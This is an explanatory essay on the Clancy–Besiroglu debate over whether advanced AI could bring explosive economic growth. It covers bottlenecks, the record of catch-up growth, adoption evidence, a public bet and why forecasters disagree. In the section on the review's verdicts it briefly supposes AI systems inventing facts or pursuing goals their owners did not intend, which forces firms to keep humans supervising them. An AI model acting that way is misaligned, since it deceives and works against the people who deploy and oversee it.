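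Clancy also argued that a boom in some sectors would not make the whole economy boom. When a product becomes very cheap and people do not want much more of it, they spend a smaller share of their money on it. Total growth is the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. A sector with 10% of spending that grows by 50% a year adds five percentage points to total growth. Once its share has fallen to 1%, the same growth rate adds half a point.

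The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. Besiroglu had mentioned the same pattern in farming, whose share of the economy collapsed after machines took over ploughing and harvesting. But this shift in spending can limit growth only if some sectors lag behind, which would not happen if AI transformed all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's formulas also include the shift already, so it explains how bottlenecks limit growth and should not count as a further obstacle.

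Growth might also be limited by too few buyers. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to output, which could reduce the returns that pay for new AI.

Clancy's last reply was that Besiroglu's political arguments assume what is in dispute. AI can overwhelm regulators or weaken workers only if it is already very powerful, and it may not be if data or some other bottleneck holds it back. This objection is partly unfair, because both forecasts assume AI that can do most or all human tasks. But rules may still prevent AI from doing tasks it is capable of, and if they delay the gains, the companies that would benefit have less money and influence to change them. For Besiroglu to be right,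 the first sectors that AI transforms would have to produce enough wealth to open up the others.

### Countries fifty years behind

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy proposed a test of how much such obstacles matter. He imagined 100 billion digital scientists handing over the blueprints for every technology that people would otherwise invent in the next fifty years. Many countries are already in a similar position, because the technology in wide use there is about fifty years behind that of the United States. They even have some advantages over the imagined case, since they can buy chips from existing factories, adopt mobile phones without first building landlines, and borrow abroad to pay for it.

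Most poorer countries do not catch up quickly. The best performers, which Clancy described as roughly the top 1%, grew about 10% a year, and perhaps 15% in a single year. The few countries that grew at 20% were almost always small ones that had discovered natural resources.

The size of the gap makes this test less decisive than it seems. At 2% growth a year, fifty years of progress multiply output per person by 2.7. A country that closed this gap in ten years, while the United States kept growing at 2%, would grow by 12.6% a year. So a country exactly fifty years behind could not grow at 20% for a decade by copying alone, even if it met no obstacles. The test is more informative about countries that started further behind and had more to copy.

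The comparison also fits some obstacles better than others. A country that is catching up has to train its engineers and managers, while an economy with abundant AI workers could copy AI systems that do those jobs. Clancy, though, mostly blamed incentives and similar frictions, which extra workers do not automatically fix. He acknowledged that the United States differs in important ways from a typical country fifty years behind, so he looked at the best performers.

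Erdil and Besiroglu draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. They point out that China sustained growth of about 10% and reached about 15% once, so their 30% threshold is only double what a large country has already achieved without AI. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that 10% had some precedent but that he found 20% "very ambitious".

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised an objection drawn from Davidson. If obstacles were all that stood in the way, people and AI systems would devote enormous resources to removing them, for example by running many experiments at once. Clancy said he was unsure, which was why he gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance. But he had run a grant programme aimed at important problems and had found it hard to persuade people to fix them. He added that markets have long offered large rewards for solving certain problems that remain unsolved. Clancy's examples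 show that strong incentives are not always enough, but not how incentives would work with the vastly larger research workforce that Davidson's argument assumes.

### Adoption so far, and a bet

Clancy said that fast AI adoption across many sectors would make him take explosive growth more seriously. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and that employment in customer service had barely changed.

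Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees a small gain in productivity but calls the signs debatable. He estimates that data-centre construction and the stock market boom have together raised US output by about 0.6%, mainly by increasing spending. Clancy's view predicts this pattern, but it is weak evidence for his forecast, because firms may be much quicker to adopt AI that can do a whole job than AI that still needs supervision.

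The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a conclusion close to Clancy's while expecting very rapid progress in AI itself. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Clancy had told 80,000 Hours that even 5% would be remarkable. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things to hold together:

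- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on human services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The first two conditions cover most of Clancy's list, and the fourth is new. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, there would be only a 33% chance that all five hold, though these chances are probably related too. The fifth may also be unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that copying AI workers and machines could produce 30% growth without any new ideas, although that result required AI workers to be cheap.

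Moll has also put money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They staked 240,000 dollars against 60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below.

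One year of 15% growth is much easier to reach than ten years of 20% growth, but the bet's deadline applies even if no AI can do most human work by then. If Moll wins because such AI has not arrived by 2033, the result will not count against Besiroglu's 65%.

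## How far economic models can be trusted, and why neither side persuaded the other

Besides pointing to specific obstacles, Clancy doubted that models designed to explain ordinary growth could forecast an economy growing ten times faster. Economists have to simplify, and they try to pick simplifications that barely affect the result, but one that is harmless at 2% growth may cause large errors at 20%. Clancy accepted the models' conclusion that AI would speed up growth, but not their estimates of how much. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change.

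Clancy gave no example of a risky simplification, but the growth equations described earlier contain one. They treat everything people can build as a single stock, so a power station counts the same as a chip. This hardly matters while the whole stock grows by a few per cent a year, but at 30% a year, whatever takes longest to build could delay the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu examined such delays and concluded that the delays would block explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. Their analysis addresses a known simplification, but Clancy was also worried about simplifications that nobody has noticed.

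Besiroglu thought economic history made 20% growth plausible enough that people should judge the case on its merits instead of waiting for better models. He did not claim that the models were flawless, but several predicted explosive growth and he knew of no devastating objection, so he thought it was a mistake to be confident that it would not happen.

Semi-endogenous growth theory fits the rise and levelling-off of growth described earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the highest long-run growth rate has been close to the highest rate of population growth, as the theory implies. Economists knew most of this when they developed the theory, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share their most important assumption, which is that investment can multiply AI workers that replace people.

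Erdil and Besiroglu are not highly confident in explosive growth, partly because predicting it means extrapolating beyond past experience. But the steady 2% growth of the past century comes from an economy in which people did most of the work, so projecting it into a fully automated economy is an extrapolation too. Distrust of models is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of growth rates, but it doesn't by itself favour a low forecast.

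### The verdicts in Erdil and Besiroglu's review

The review considers nine objections to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation could be enough to prevent it, though this would generally take lasting global coordination. They rated the other eight as follows.

| Objection | Would it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|
| Some inputs cannot grow through investment | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | Unlikely |
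| AI will not reliably do what people want | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human work | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit production | Very unlikely |

Clancy and Besiroglu barely touched on two of these. The first is unreliable AI, which Besiroglu mentioned only in his closing remarks. If AI systems invent facts or pursue goals their owners did not intend, firms will keep people to supervise them and make the important decisions. The effect on output is the same as if AI could not do those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could block explosive growth if it kept people on 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution were about a third. With those values, output rises eightfold, as noted earlier,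 which is 23% a year if it happens over a decade. That is below their 30% threshold for explosive growth but above the 20% used in the debate.

Statistical agencies can also mismeasure growth, because they can be slow to count new products and they miss much of the value of free ones such as Wikipedia. But the known errors are small. One estimate in the review is that counting free content would have raised measured US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

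Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI able to do most or all tasks arrives this century. Elsewhere they gave even odds that both would happen, which implies somewhat better than even odds of explosive growth if such AI arrives. They warned that their review was "perhaps not very balanced". They had searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments, but had come to favour the case for explosive growth and so dealt with some objections briefly.

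### Clancy's closing argument

At the end of the debate, Clancy connected his distrust of models to his doubts about AI itself. Anyone forecasting a world transformed by AI has to rely mostly on reasoning, because there is little relevant data. If people can foresee such a world by reasoning, a machine with vastly more intelligence will have a powerful tool for remaking the world. Clancy leaned towards the view that intelligence is "too weak a light to see very far", in which case AI may change the world more slowly and less than many people expect.

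Predicting an economy and working in one are different jobs, so the doubt about AI does not follow from the doubt about forecasting. People in 1880 could not have described the economy of 1980, but they and their descendants built it by trying things and keeping what worked. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author, gave the example of the light bulb in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The basic idea was simple, since hot things glow, but Thomas Edison had to test many filaments and then build power stations and lines because homes had no electricity.

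Erdil shares Clancy's low opinion of pure reasoning. He told Patel that the world contains too much detail for anyone to work out without observing it. He did not think this would stop AI from transforming the economy, because a larger economy can collect more data and run more experiments. The earlier calculation, in which investment pays for more copies of AI workers, doesn't depend on exceptional intelligence either, since it assumes each copy is only as productive as an average American worker.

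Clancy's argument does count against some of Besiroglu's replies. For example, Besiroglu said that simulation could replace some slow experiments. Clancy distrusts reasoning used in place of data, and simulation would be a case of that.

Uncertainty about how much intelligence can achieve also weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's reply that the obstacles are related. If the obstacles all depend on what intelligence can achieve, and it turns out to achieve little, many of them could be serious at once. Their paper treats the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question. Their only estimate is that a brain twice as large might be worth four times as much, and they say this could be naive.

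### What the two men said later

In his last remarks, Besiroglu called any probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75% reasonable. Clancy's estimate was 10% to 20%, only five percentage points below that range at its highest. Clancy did not raise his estimate, and he gave the same one in his later interview with 80,000 Hours.

At the end of the debate, Clancy proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again once output per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%. At the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider more realistic, it would take 23 to 28 years.

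By April 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil were leaving Epoch to run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They told Patel that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does was still a long way off. Erdil expected it around 2045 and Besiroglu about five years earlier. These are forecasts of when the debate's condition might be met, at least for work done on a computer, not of how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

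Besiroglu also put less weight on intelligence than he had in 2023, when he imagined a thousand times more thought going into research. He now said that a shortage of good reasoning was not holding back growth, and that faster growth would also need better supply chains, new inventions in many industries and customers for the products. He compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which leaves out the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law and finance. This brought him closer to Clancy on what intelligence can do, but they still disagreed about growth, because Besiroglu expected AI to expand the whole workforce while investment expanded everything else.

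Besiroglu had also become more hopeful about the politics. In the debate he had worried about workers losing their influence. He later told Patel that AI could have broad public support, because many Americans own homes or have retirement savings that would gain enormously from automation. Such support would give governments a reason to allow automation, but members of licensed professions, Clancy's example, might still oppose it because they could lose more in wages than they gain on their savings.

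Mechanize gives Besiroglu a commercial interest in the question. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger thezvi quotes the announcement in which the company presents the 60 trillion dollars a year paid to the world's workers as its potential market and says that completely automating labour would probably bring explosive growth. Patel is one of its investors, as he disclosed with the interview. According to Fortune, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of AI safety, and other critics questioned Epoch's integrity. Besiroglu gave his 65% forecast two years before the company was launched, so the commercial interest cannot explain it, but it is a reason for caution about any increase in his confidence since then. Patel's introduction describes both founders as "convinced" that explosive growth will come, a much stronger position than the review's conclusion.

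In October 2025, Besiroglu gave a talk at Stanford on why economists and AI experts disagree. The abstract, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025), contrasts economists who expect 2% growth more or less indefinitely with AI researchers who predict Dyson spheres, vast structures that would surround a star to capture its energy. According to Alma Mater's report on the talk, also titled *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu cited a survey in which leading growth economists overwhelmingly expected growth of about 2% a year for the next century, and most were 90% sure it would stay between 1% and 4%.

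He also offered a short argument for explosive growth. A chip with about the computing power of a human brain costs around $50,000. With software as efficient as the brain, it could match a worker's output and pay for itself in a year, so the AI workforce could double every year, but only if the owners spent everything the chips earned on more chips. If they reinvested 20%, the workforce would grow by 20% a year. The earlier formula, which also includes the buildings and machines that AI workers would need, gives growth of only 13% at $50,000 a worker and a saving rate of 20%.

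According to Alma Mater, Besiroglu thought economists were sceptical because they base their expectations on the steady growth since the Second World War, prefer simple models tied to observable data, and study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper rather than what new abilities might do. The last point does not apply to Clancy, who accepted the new abilities for the sake of argument and still expected growth to stay below 20%.

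### Why the arguments changed so few minds

Clancy gave his own explanation for the continued disagreement in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 2026). The essay appeared under the magazine's name, but its writer is a sceptic who took part in the 2023 dialogue, so he must be Clancy. He wrote that people were still making the same arguments and that neither side had persuaded the other.

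He pointed to a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham that sorts published forecasts into two groups. Almost all the economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3% a year, while people in the AI industry expect much more, up to 30%. Economists as a whole may be less certain than the chart suggests. In a survey that Clancy and Besiroglu cited in 2023, only 20% of economic experts thought AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, but 61% were uncertain.

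Clancy's main evidence came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 80 experts. Among other things, participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The institute shared each group's arguments with the other and rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say.

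| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The gap grew from a factor of five to a factor of ten, or twelve according to the essay. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

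The tournament question did not assume that advanced AI would exist, so some of the gap may have been about whether it would ever arrive. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% did assume it. If such AI has an 80% chance of arriving, as Besiroglu thought, his estimate becomes 8% to 16%. This is still higher than the typical superforecaster's figure, which makes Clancy look less sceptical, especially as his estimate is for a decade of 20% growth, a much harder test than one year above 15%.

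Clancy concluded that the arguments on both sides were weak. People start with some probability and should change it only as much as new evidence justifies. He admitted that calling an argument weak because it persuades nobody is close to circular, so he also examined the arguments themselves. He started with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes or stays ordinary depending on the assumptions. Someone who does not already know which assumptions are right will learn little from the model about which outcome to expect.

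Such a gap can last even if both people see the same evidence and update correctly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Suppose Clancy starts with a 15% probability of explosive growth and Besiroglu with 65%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Clancy should move to 26% and Besiroglu to 79%. The evidence would have to be about ten times as likely, rather than twice, to bring Clancy to 65%.

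In Asterisk, Clancy wrote that people's starting beliefs came from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. This explains why weak arguments would leave people far apart, but not why the superforecasters' median halved while the experts' stayed the same. If everyone had agreed on how strong the arguments were, both groups should have moved in the same direction. The groups may also have disagreed about which arguments were good, or the superforecasters may have been influenced mainly by one another.

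A believer in explosive growth could answer that a lifetime in a rich country is a small sample, which leaves out China's boom and the great accelerations in growth earlier in history. A failure to persuade also doesn't show that an argument is weak, since the listeners may be giving recent experience too much weight. Clancy could reply that he already allowed for this by giving explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, which is high for something that has not happened in more than a century of American growth.

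Other writers trace the disagreement to causes that are easier to investigate. Coey attributes it largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. AI Frontiers reports that forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, and traces the range to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. These explanations are compatible with Clancy's, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past will also expect past bottlenecks to persist. But if bottlenecks are the main disagreement, evidence about how quickly AI gets past them could change minds on both sides, which two months of argument did not do.
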